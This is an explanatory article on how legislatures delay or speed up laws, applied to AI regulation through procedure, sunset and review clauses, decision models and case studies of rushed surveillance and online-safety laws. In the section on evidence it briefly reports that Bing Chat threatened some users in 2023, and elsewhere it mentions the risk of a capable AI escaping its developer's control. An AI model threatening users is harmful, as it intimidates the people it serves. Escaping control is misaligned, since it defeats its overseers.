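# Legislative delay and AI law: committees, second chambers, start dates, expiry dates and reviews

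## How legislatures slow a law down

Legislative delay is the time between a formal proposal for a law and the day the law binds anyone. More broadly, the term also covers the dates that legislators write into a law for ending or reviewing it. Most of this delay is deliberate. Committees examine bills before the full chamber votes, second chambers send bills back with changes, and a statute may not take effect until months or years after it passes. Delay is harder to manage for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) because the systems a bill covers can change a good deal before it passes.

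### From proposal to passage

The United Kingdom's Parliament has two chambers, the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. A bill can start in either. First reading is a formality, and at second reading members debate the bill's principle. At committee stage, a group of members, or sometimes the whole House, goes through the text clause by clause and votes on amendments. The full House can amend the bill again at report stage and holds its last vote at third reading. The other House then repeats all these stages. A government can add a step called pre-legislative scrutiny, in which it publishes a draft bill for a committee to examine before formal introduction.

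Some delay is compulsory. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, at least three clear sitting days must pass between report stage and third reading in the Lords, while the Commons can go straight from one to the other.

If the second House changes a bill, the bill passes back and forth between the two Houses until they agree on one text or the bill falls. This is called ping-pong. Each House can accept the other's amendment, reject it with a reason, or offer a substitute. If one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it ("double insistence"), the whole bill falls. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong* gives the European Parliamentary Elections Bill of 1997–98 as an example.

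Ping-pong can be quick. Guidance from the UK Parliament sets no interval before it starts, and several rounds can take place in one day. If the two Houses cannot agree, the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 allow the Commons to pass almost any bill without the Lords' consent, but only after some delay, normally in the following session. Ministers seldom want to wait that long, so they usually bargain, which gives the Lords leverage. Seven bills have become law without the Lords' consent under the Acts, according to the UK government's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019).

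The United States Congress also has two chambers, but a bill there can stall much earlier, in committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and each committee's chair chooses which ones get attention. A chosen bill may have a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against it. It then normally needs a markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

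After that the House of Representatives can move fast. Most of the bills it considers go through under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so a senator can filibuster, meaning threaten to talk or obstruct without limit. Ending a filibuster through a cloture vote usually takes three-fifths of the Senate and several days. The chambers then settle their differences by trading amendments or through a joint conference committee. The President has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill dies if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so opponents can defeat it by delaying it long enough.

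In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on an identical text in at most three readings. They usually do so through a trilogue, a closed negotiation that also includes the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, traces them to informal meetings held in the early 1990s to speed up lawmaking.

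They worked by that measure. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term the two institutions settled 86% of proposals at first reading, and no file has needed a third reading for a decade. The term's 973 trilogue meetings averaged a little over three per negotiated file. The faster process reduces scrutiny. Before talks start, a parliamentary committee adopts a negotiating mandate, and a tenth of the Parliament's members can force a vote of the full chamber on it. Members challenged 20 of 187 such mandates during the term and lost every time. After negotiators reach a deal, members can still propose amendments in theory, but any amendment that passes sends the text back to the Council for renegotiation. In a case that Del Monte cites, an EU court criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes.

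### Delay written into the law

The start date of a legal duty is the day it begins to apply, which may be years after the law is enacted. In the UK, an act with no provision for its start date takes effect on Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, according to *Commencement*, a part of Erskine May, the standard handbook on parliamentary procedure. An act can instead set a waiting period or let a minister choose the date. UK government guidance to drafters calls for at least two months between Royal Assent and the start date unless there is good reason for a shorter gap.

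A sunrise clause delays a duty until stated conditions are met, such as the publication of technical standards that companies need to comply. This protects companies from a duty they cannot yet carry out, but it risks letting whoever controls the condition decide when the duty starts.

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A delay in passing the renewal can therefore cause a law to lapse even if no one wanted it to.

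A review clause is a milder measure that requires a report on how the law is working by a set date but leaves the law in force. Some legislatures require less. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 obliges the government to review the act and take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no deadline and does not require the government to publish a report (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related*, 2025).

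Delaying a law before it passes has different drawbacks from delaying it afterwards, and people arguing about "slow" law often confuse the two. While a bill is before the legislature, members can change any of its wording by winning a vote, but nobody has the law's protection and companies have no settled text to prepare for. Once it passes, companies can read their duties and hire accordingly, but correcting a mistake takes a second law.

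The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, those that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. To postpone the start of those duties and make some other changes, the EU institutions recently had to repeat the whole legislative process. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Council's negotiating position to 13 March 2026, the deal with the Parliament to 7 May and final approval to 29 June. That was quick by EU standards, but still a good deal of work for a change that consisted largely of new dates. A sunset clause adds a further difficulty because legislators must find time to renew the law by a particular day, which the law's opponents know in advance.

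### The pacing problem, and how long three laws took

The usual argument against legislative delay is based on the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book-length collection on the problem. In his chapter, Marchant argues that computing power, DNA sequencing and several other technologies were improving exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over the same decades.

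In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied deadlines for cleaning up ozone pollution to the ozone standard but made no allowance for changes to that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Passing the law faster would not have helped, because the problem was in how it was written. Marchant's proposed remedies include faster rule-making, but also sunset clauses and mandatory periodic reviews, which deal with laws becoming outdated after they pass.

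How slow is slow? Official records and a public tracker of digital regulation give dates for three recent laws.

| Law | Formal proposal | Final vote | End of the count | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 (entry into force) | About 39 months |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | 23 October 2024 | 11 June 2025 | 19 June 2025 (Royal Assent) | Just under 8 months |
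| Japan's AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 (most provisions in force) | Just over 3 months |

The AI Act finished at first reading but took 37 months to reach its final vote, which is long even by EU standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives an average of 17 months for files under the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP) that finished at first reading in 2019–2024, and 39 months for those that went to a second.

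The trilogue, the three-way negotiation between the EU institutions, took up only a small part of the time needed to pass the AI Act. The Council needed until December 2022 to agree its own position, and the Parliament until June 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the trilogue then ran from June to December 2023, less than six months. Votes, signature, publication and a 20-day wait took almost eight more months between the political deal of 9 December 2023 and entry into force. Shortening the two years before the trilogue would probably save more time than shortening the trilogue itself.

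Measuring only to entry into force also understates the delay, because some duties apply later. Under the 2026 changes, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Those for high-risk systems inside other products apply from 2 August 2028.

The UK act is mainly a data-protection law, but it got caught up in a dispute about AI and copyright. It started in the Lords, as the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) shows, and passed there on 5 February 2025, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. It had broad cross-party support, but a long ping-pong between the two Houses over AI training held up the last stages, as Linkomies (2025) reported in *Data (Use and Access) Bill 2025 becomes law*. Its eight months in Parliament somewhat understate the delay. A&O Shearman's *Data (Use and Access)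 Act gets Royal Assent* (2025) counts it as the third version of data reform that successive governments had put forward. Many of its provisions still needed separate commencement regulations after Royal Assent, as Wilkins (2025) explains in *The Data (Use and Access) Act receives Royal Assent*.

Japan's AI act took three months to pass through parliament, but about ten months counting the preparation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the bill reached parliament on 28 February 2025 and passed the lower house on 24 April and the upper house on 28 May. The lawyer Fukuoka (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く* ("Making sense of the new AI law"), traces it back to a government study group that began work in August 2024 and took public comments on its draft findings until late January. The chapters that create a national AI plan and a strategic headquarters could take up to three more months to come into force.

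These figures are good enough to show that a law on digital technology can take about three months in one place and more than three years in another. They are a poor basis for ranking legislatures, because the three laws differ too much in what they require and the official start date falls at a different stage of the actual work on each.

### Telling a good law from a strict one

The speed of lawmaking matters only in relation to the law it produces, so judging a delay requires some standard for the law itself. Five questions make up most of that standard, and observers who disagree about how tightly to regulate AI can still agree on many of the answers.

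- Did the law survive in court? A ruling that strikes down part of a law counts most heavily when somebody had warned legislators of the defect.
- How soon did the legislature amend or repeal it? An early change suggests a mistake, though it may also be ordinary upkeep, so the reason for the change matters as much as the date.
- Could its duties be applied when they fell due? Companies need to know what compliance involves, and a regulator has to exist and be ready.
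- Did it cover the technology that existed by then? The comparison is with what people were using when the duties began, which may be very different from what the drafters had in front of them.
- Did legislators correct known errors before passage? This is the most direct test of whether the waiting was useful, since time in committee is worth little if members hear about a fault and leave it in.

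A law can do well on one question and badly on another, and the AI Act's slow passage helped it on coverage. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different purposes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the proposal was still under discussion. The Council's position of December 2022 covered general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament added rules for the models underlying them in June 2023. If the Act had passed in the average 17 months, it would have been finished before ChatGPT was released.

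The EU AI Act does worse on whether its duties could be applied on time, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The act also needed amending within 23 months of entering into force. One of the amendments bans using AI to generate sexual images of people without their consent, which the original act had not covered despite its long passage.

The five questions are about a law's quality, which here means whether it does what its makers intended. They don't cover strictness, which is how much a law demands and what happens to those who disobey. People will decide how strict a law should be according to their politics. A demanding law can be clearer, more enforceable and more durable than a lenient one, which may be so vague that nobody knows what it permits.

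The questions favour lenient laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* that Japan's legislators deliberately left stringent rules and penalties out of the act. It requires little of businesses beyond cooperating with government measures. Companies have little reason to challenge such an act in court, and the government has few duties it might need to postpone, so the act could score well for years. It is fairer to compare laws that demand roughly the same amount, or an early and a late version of the same bill.

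## Deciding whether to legislate now or wait

A legislature facing a new technology can pass a law before anyone knows much about the technology's effects, or it can wait to learn more and leave people unprotected in the meantime. There is a fairly good theory of what the better choice depends on, but no formula for making it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

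Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. The pollution is now well known, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is hard.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to put right. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. They draw attention to neglected remedies, such as keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one. For a legislature, the nearest equivalent is a law that it can easily amend or repeal.

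Croy doubts this advice because making a decision easy to correct costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending. People in 1908 could hardly have budgeted for monitoring a kind of pollution they had not imagined. Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerates how little we know about the effects of new technologies. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than they could have forecast the car's in 1908.

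The historical record mostly supports Croy on that last point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where competent organisations run the equipment and almost everyone accepts strict control. They had more trouble when the harm occurred in a way scientists had only just discovered, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The article places AI in another difficult group, "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks.

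"Should we regulate AI now?" is too broad a question. Legislators already understand how fraud and sexual abuse images hurt people, including when an AI system produces them. They know much less about how a highly capable AI system might escape its developer's control. A legislature could reasonably act at once on the familiar harms and take longer over the others.

### What waiting is worth

Economists say that waiting has option value when a decision is hard to undo and better information is on the way. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, sets out the standard result. A firm considering an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should generally demand more than a small expected profit, because investing now means giving up the chance to decide later, when it knows more.

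Laws resemble such investments. A legislature cannot recover the time it spends on a bill, and the bill may turn out to be a mistake. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues that applies the idea to lawmaking. In that model lawmakers have more reason to delay if:

- they cannot recover the cost of making the law;
- the circumstances that the law deals with are becoming more certain;
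- the value of having the law grows over time;
- the law would bring only small benefits in the short run.

A simple example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that a rule passed today has a 0.4 chance of being a bad one, and that a bad rule costs society 100 in some unit. After 12 months of study the chance falls to 0.2. Waiting then cuts the expected cost of error from 40 to 20, a gain of 20. Against this stands the harm that the law would have prevented during the year. In general, waiting *T* months pays if

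(chance of a bad rule now − chance after *T* months) × cost of a bad rule > harm per month × *T*

Waiting a year is worthwhile if the harm is less than about 1.7 a month. A harm of 1 a month adds up to 12 over the year, which is low enough to justify waiting, but 3 a month adds up to 36, and the legislature should then act now. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Gain from waiting a year | Cost of waiting a year | Better choice |
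|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 1 a month | 20 | 12 | Wait |
| Harm of 3 a month | 20 | 36 | Act now |
| Harm of 1, and a bad rule costs only 20 because repeal is easy | 4 | 12 | Act now |
| Harm of 3, and a bad rule costs 200 because repeal is hard | 40 | 36 | Wait |
| Harm of 1, and slow learning (the chance of a bad rule falls only to 0.35) | 5 | 12 | Act now |
| Harm of 1, plus a 2% chance during the year of an irreversible loss of 500 | 20 | 22 | Act now |

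In the rows on repeal, a bad rule costs 10 a year for as long as it lasts. A legislature that can repeal its mistakes within two years therefore has little to gain from waiting, while one that will be stuck with them for twenty should be much more careful. A sunset clause can justify acting earlier because it limits how long a bad rule lasts.

In the last row, a small chance of irreversible harm is enough to reverse the answer. The legislature should wait if the chance is 1% and act if it is 2%. Unfortunately, this is also the hardest number to estimate, and I doubt that anyone can tell 1% from 2% for a technology with no track record. Legislating can also cause irreversible losses, if a bad law prevents a useful invention that nobody makes later.

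The legislature can also wait for only part of the year. Suppose the chance of a bad rule falls to 0.3 in the first three months, because hearings reveal the obvious mistakes, and takes another nine months to reach 0.2. At a harm of 3 a month, the first three months bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 9, while the next nine bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 27. The legislature should therefore hold its hearings and then pass the law. It should continue studying the bill only while another month of study is worth more than the harm done in that month.

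The model leaves out some important things, including the risk that the legislature loses its chance to act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning that a postponed decision counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later. A legislature keeps the legal right, but it may lose the majority, the time or the public interest that the bill needs. Meanwhile, as Collingridge pointed out, the technology becomes harder to control. If there is a 10% chance that the legislature loses its chance and a harm of 1 a month then continues for ten years, waiting adds 12 to the expected harm, which is more than the net gain of 8 in the table's first row.

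People also respond to a law's start date. In Fagan and Khan's own model, a crisis may arrive at an unknown time and does less damage if the law is already in force. Lawmakers announce when the law will take effect, and citizens then decide how much to spend on precautions that make the law work better. The later the date, the less they spend, because the crisis is more likely to come first. Homeowners will repair their houses if they expect a sea wall soon, but not if they expect it after the flood. The best date is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens ignored the announcement. The model assumes that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, which is a strong assumption when a law's targets oppose it.

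How long to wait also depends on how the law is worded. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats vagueness as a form of flexibility, because a general standard such as "take reasonable care" can cover new cases without amendment, so lawmakers need less information before they pass it. Detailed rules in a fast-changing field justify a longer wait. However, a vague law passed early gives companies less guidance on what it requires.

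### The case for speed

The most familiar argument for legislating quickly is the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than law. Over the AI Act's 39 months, a measure of AI capability would grow about ninefold if it doubled every twelve months, about ninetyfold if it doubled every six, and more than 800-fold if it doubled every four.

Those figures measure capability, and harm may not grow with it. If it does, assuming a constant monthly harm understates the harm from waiting. In the worked example, a harm that starts at 1 a month and doubles every four months totals 28 over the year instead of 12, and waiting is no longer the better choice.

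Fast change also weakens the case for waiting because waiting helps only if legislators learn more about the technology that the law will govern. If the technology changes as quickly as they learn about it, the chance of a bad rule may still be 0.4 a year later. A legislature that waits for AI to change more slowly could wait for a very long time.

The argument for legislating now is strongest when the harm is already happening. In September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the UK minister responsible for digital policy, promised a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections for children into devices. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the government had given the industry three months in June to set out how it would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Apple and Google offered significant changes, but Nandy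 said these did not match the scale of the problem. She said that about 9,000 child sexual abuse offences a year involve an online element, and she was unwilling to rely on the companies' goodwill "while harm is being done now".

Waiting longer would have given ministers little new evidence about whether children were being harmed. The remaining uncertainty was about how to write the duty, and Nandy promised to work with other members of the House to get that right. The government also said it would reconsider whether a law was needed if the platforms found technical solutions in the meantime. The threat of a law may therefore achieve some of the law's aims before it passes, provided that companies believe the threat.

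Supporters of speed often invoke the precautionary principle for harms that have not happened yet. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI. It cites the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. Critics quoted in the paper reply that the danger from AI is neither imminent nor likely, and that regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits. The Rio wording does not really settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

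*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a narrower argument that seems to me more useful. When an AI system is connected to critical infrastructure, a failure can spread quickly to other systems that people depend on for their safety, so regulators may need to act on early test results that reveal a dangerous capability, before anyone has worked out the exact probability of an accident. The argument depends on how closely the systems are connected, so it gives a much stronger reason to move quickly on AI that helps run a power grid than on AI that recommends films.

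Economic theory also addresses whether to control a business activity before it starts or correct it afterwards. Bocconi University's *When to Step in* summarises a study by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren. They favour early control where uncertainty is high and the activity is hard to undo, as they think is the case in digital markets. One example is Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which regulators approved and later had reason to regret. Where the activity is easy to reverse and its results are easy to observe, regulators can let it go ahead and learn from it.

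Companies can also deliberately make reversal more expensive, for instance by merging two platforms' systems after a takeover. A regulator that plans to wait has to allow for this, since the firms it is watching have a reason to make themselves hard to separate. However, the threat of later intervention can also deter businesses from projects that would have benefited society.

### The case for waiting

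The main argument for waiting is that bad laws last. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky". Once a law is in force, companies reorganise around it and some people come to earn their living from compliance, so even a poor law gains defenders. Mistakes made in a big market can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a US standard, and people only later understood how the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it harmed health.

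Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes a rule that outlived the technology it was written for. US regulations require the driver of a stopped long-haul truck to set out warning triangles. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. Warning lights on the truck would be an easy substitute, but when Frazier was writing, regulators had not approved them, and some unions wanted to keep the old rule.

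These cases are real, but the authors picked them to make a point, and it is easy to think of laws that legislatures have changed quickly. The EU's AI Act is one, though the effort of amending it suggests that "sticky" is a fair description even of laws that do get changed.

Definitions are especially likely to become outdated. Several AI bills have used computing power to decide which models they cover, on the theory that models trained with more of it are more dangerous. Dickinson and Frazier criticise two of them, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act. As training runs get bigger, a threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models ends up covering ordinary ones, and computing power may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

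Broad wording reduces this problem but does not remove it. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects original works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to works that people make with AI.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Courts need no new statute to ask whether a company designed an AI product defectively or failed to warn its users. Lawsuits also bring out facts that legislators could not have known in advance.

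The weakness of this approach is that courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. Damages can compensate for a crash or a false accusation but are little use against a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, system-wide risks may call for temporary statutes aimed at specific gaps. Their argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for ordinary accidents than for the risks that most worry supporters of precaution.

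### The evidence dilemma

Both cases depend on evidence, and there is not enough of it for many AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

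This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched while society waited. The report discusses that risk and also the risk of entrenching the wrong rules. It treats the shortage of evidence as something people can work on, which raises the question of who should have to produce it.

The question of whether to legislate now or wait was behind a 2025 dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised some politicians, investors and researchers for demanding too much evidence before regulating. One target was a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, who had argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

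Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased in ways that make AI look safer than it is. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle social bias, are harder to measure than others. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

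Casper and colleagues also note that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy later made similar arguments. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose those ties.

The history shows that people can demand evidence as a stalling tactic, but it doesn't show that everyone who demands it is stalling. An author's business interests are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. I think the most important part of the paper is its distinction between rules about substance, which tell developers what they may build, and rules about process, which make them document, test and report. Casper and colleagues argue that a shortage of evidence is a reason to pass process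 rules soon, because without them the evidence may never appear.

In the worked example, a reporting duty would speed up learning. Suppose a year of waiting lowers the chance of a bad rule from 0.4 to only 0.35 without the duty, but to 0.2 with it. The duty is then worth 15, minus its cost. It also gives legislators something useful to do while they wait.

The two camps are closer on this than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues object that this proposal gave regulators no particular role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, also calls for policymakers to set up reporting by developers of the most advanced systems.

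Reporting rules can go wrong too. US law requires federal agencies to write environmental impact statements, which can cost from $250,000 to $2 million each, according to Dickinson and Frazier. They cite the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, which found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. Reports reduce uncertainty only if someone with the right expertise reads them, so a reporting duty for AI needs a regulator with the staff to use the reports, or at least a requirement to publish them so that outside researchers can use them.

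### Who asks for delay

People on both sides of the argument ask for delay when it suits them. Opponents of regulation want more study before a law passes, and supporters of the proposed US moratorium on state AI laws wanted the states to hold off. Supporters of regulation often want developers to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development. In its model, the value of an extra month depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows in advance. Legislatures face much the same problem when they consider waiting, because a pause is worth more if people learn something during it.

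Delay also moves money and risk from one group to another. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Posner and Gersen, 2007) argues that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the costs and benefits arrive and therefore who gets them. Every month without a rule benefits a company with a risky product on the market at the expense of the people exposed to it.

Posner and Gersen study timing rules, which are constitutional or legislative restrictions on when laws can be made. They argue that legislatures should use such rules to prevent careless deliberation and to stop legislators from putting their own interests ahead of the public's. The gap of three sitting days before third reading in the House of Lords is a modest example. It applies to bills in general, so nobody can have designed it to help or hurt a particular one.

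A delay proposed for a single bill deserves more suspicion, and it is sensible to ask what legislators will know at the end of it that they do not know now. Biologists had a decent answer in the 1970s, when they halted some of the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that experts used the pause to assess the danger and that the work then resumed under tighter laboratory safety rules. No catastrophe followed, although the article says this may have been luck.

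## What happens when technology law is rushed

Fast-tracking a bill means passing it in days or weeks by shortening or skipping normal scrutiny. Many people believe this produces bad law, and they usually cite failures, which are easier to remember. The table therefore also includes quick laws that worked, and one slow law for comparison.

| Law | Introduction to final approval | Scrutiny cut short | Outcome |
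|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Retention Directive (2006) | 5 months | Party leaders set aside much of the committee's text | Court annulled it after 8 years |
| UK Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act (2014) | 4 days | All Commons stages in one day | High Court ruled against its main sections after 1 year |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | 9 months | None (the slow comparison) | High Court ruled against part of it after 17 months |
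| Australia's Assistance and Access Act (2018) | 11 weeks | 173 government amendments on the last day | In force, but an official monitor called for changes in 2020 |
| EU Digital COVID Certificate Regulation (2021) | 13 weeks | No impact assessment and no normal committee stage | Worked on time and expired in 2023 |
| US law on the sale of TikTok (2024) | 7 weeks | No Senate committee vote | Supreme Court upheld it, but the President put off enforcing it |
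| Australia's social media minimum age law (2024) | 8 days | About one day for public submissions | Duties began on time in December 2025 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) | 13 weeks | None obvious | No major failure so far, but few duties to test |

### Data retention in the EU and the UK

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Commission proposed that phone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications for the police, showing who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The European Parliament approved a text 84 days after the proposal. Its two largest party groups had agreed the wording with the Council, and that wording protected privacy less than the version adopted by Parliament's own committee. The EU's data protection supervisor had already called the case for the measure unconvincing.

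The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive on 8 April 2014, relying mainly on the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data, according to Just Security, a website on law and security policy. *The Data Retention Directive Never Existed* (Rauhofer and Mac Síthigh, 2014) says the directive was disproportionate, meaning that it intruded on those rights more than its purpose could justify. Among other things, it set no limits on national authorities' access to the records, such as requiring approval by a court or an independent body. The ruling made the directive void from the start, but companies had already been keeping the records for years.

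It is hard to say how much of this was due to haste. Governments had been discussing data retention since 2004, and legislators had heard the privacy objections before they voted. A longer procedure would have given critics more chances to win, but it might equally have ended in the same vote.

The ruling left the UK government unsure whether it could still make companies keep the records. It announced an emergency bill on 10 July 2014, and Parliament passed it in four days, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an official watchdog. The government told the Commons that the bill only restated existing law and that companies' cooperation had reached a "tipping point" (Parallel Parliament, *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill Debate*, 2014). But Privacy International's *No slow DRIP* claimed that the bill drastically expanded the state's spying powers. MPs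 had one day in the Commons to assess these conflicting claims, and *No slow DRIP* reported that 49 of them had opposed the timetable.

The government had known about the problem for three months. Chris Bryant, an opposition spokesman quoted on the website of David Davis MP, said it was an emergency only because ministers had "spent three months making [their] mind up" and Parliament was about to go on holiday. According to UK Parliament's *Handling of Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill* (2014), a House of Lords committee accepted that legislation was urgent but called the fast-tracking "a matter of concern", because the government had given no sign before 10 July that it might be necessary. Ministers could have published a draft in May and still met the deadline.

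According to Open Rights Group's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*, the High Court found the act's first two sections incompatible with European privacy rights on 17 July 2015, exactly a year after it became law. The government appealed, and the act stayed in use until it expired at the end of 2016.

That expiry date was one of the concessions the government made to pass the bill quickly. The opposition had insisted on it, and the government also accepted six-monthly reports and a full review of the older surveillance law, according to the Lords debate on Parallel Parliament. These concessions did nothing to fix the bill's faults in July 2014, but they required Parliament to return to the subject.

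Parliament legislated on data retention again in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, this time after thorough scrutiny. The government published a draft bill in November 2015, three parliamentary committees examined it, and the bill then spent nine months in Parliament. Even so, in April 2018 the High Court ruled that part of the act was unlawful because it let officials obtain retained records for purposes other than fighting serious crime, and without approval from a court or independent body. The Court of Justice had objected four years earlier to the lack of independent approval. Ministers changed the rules in October 2018.

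Parliament therefore had plenty of time to correct a known fault but left it in. The government, however, disputed how far the 2014 ruling applied to national laws, and the Court of Justice did not settle the point until 21 December 2016, three weeks after the act received Royal Assent. The sunset clause had made the rushed 2014 act more acceptable, but it also set a deadline for its more careful replacement. The 2014 act was due to expire ten days after the judgment, so Parliament could not comfortably wait for the court.

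### Two Australian laws

Australia's Assistance and Access Act lets police and intelligence agencies require technology companies to help them access encrypted messages. The government published a draft in August 2018 and introduced the bill on 20 September, but the final stages were rushed. A parliamentary committee cut its inquiry short at the government's urging and reported on 5 December. The next day the government put forward 173 amendments, and both chambers passed the bill before their summer break. The opposition Labor Party dropped its own amendments in the Senate so that the agencies would have the powers over Christmas.

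The act bars the government from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. Companies and security researchers complained that the definition was unclear, and members had only hours to study the final wording. In 2020 the official who monitors Australia's national security laws recommended that an independent body approve the compulsory orders, a job the act gives to agency heads and ministers. European judges had found much the same lack of independent approval in data retention law in 2014, so Australian legislators could have known about the problem before they passed the act.

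Australia moved faster still on its social media law, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government introduced the bill on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee accepted submissions for about a day, received some 15,000 and reported on 26 November. Parliament passed the bill on 29 November.

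Much of the work that normally comes before a law was done after this one passed. Parliament had in effect approved an aim and left others to find out whether it was practical. The duty did not apply until 10 December 2025, and in the intervening year the government ran a trial of methods for checking users' ages. It also reversed its plan to exempt YouTube.

Platforms acted when the duty began. In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator announced that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is good evidence that platforms could apply the duty on time, but weaker evidence of the effect on children. One child may hold several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another with a false age or move to a service the law does not cover. A count taken after five weeks also cannot show whether eight days was enough time to consider the bill, and it will take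 longer to establish whether the law improves children's health or safety. Reddit challenged the law in Australia's High Court in December 2025, arguing that it restricts political communication.

### Fast laws that held up

In March 2021 the European Commission proposed a common digital certificate showing that a traveller had been vaccinated against COVID-19, tested or recently infected. The Commission skipped its usual impact assessment, and the European Parliament used an urgent procedure that bypassed the normal committee stage. The certificates came into use across the EU on 1 July, in time for the summer holidays. Legislators renewed the scheme once and let it expire in June 2023.

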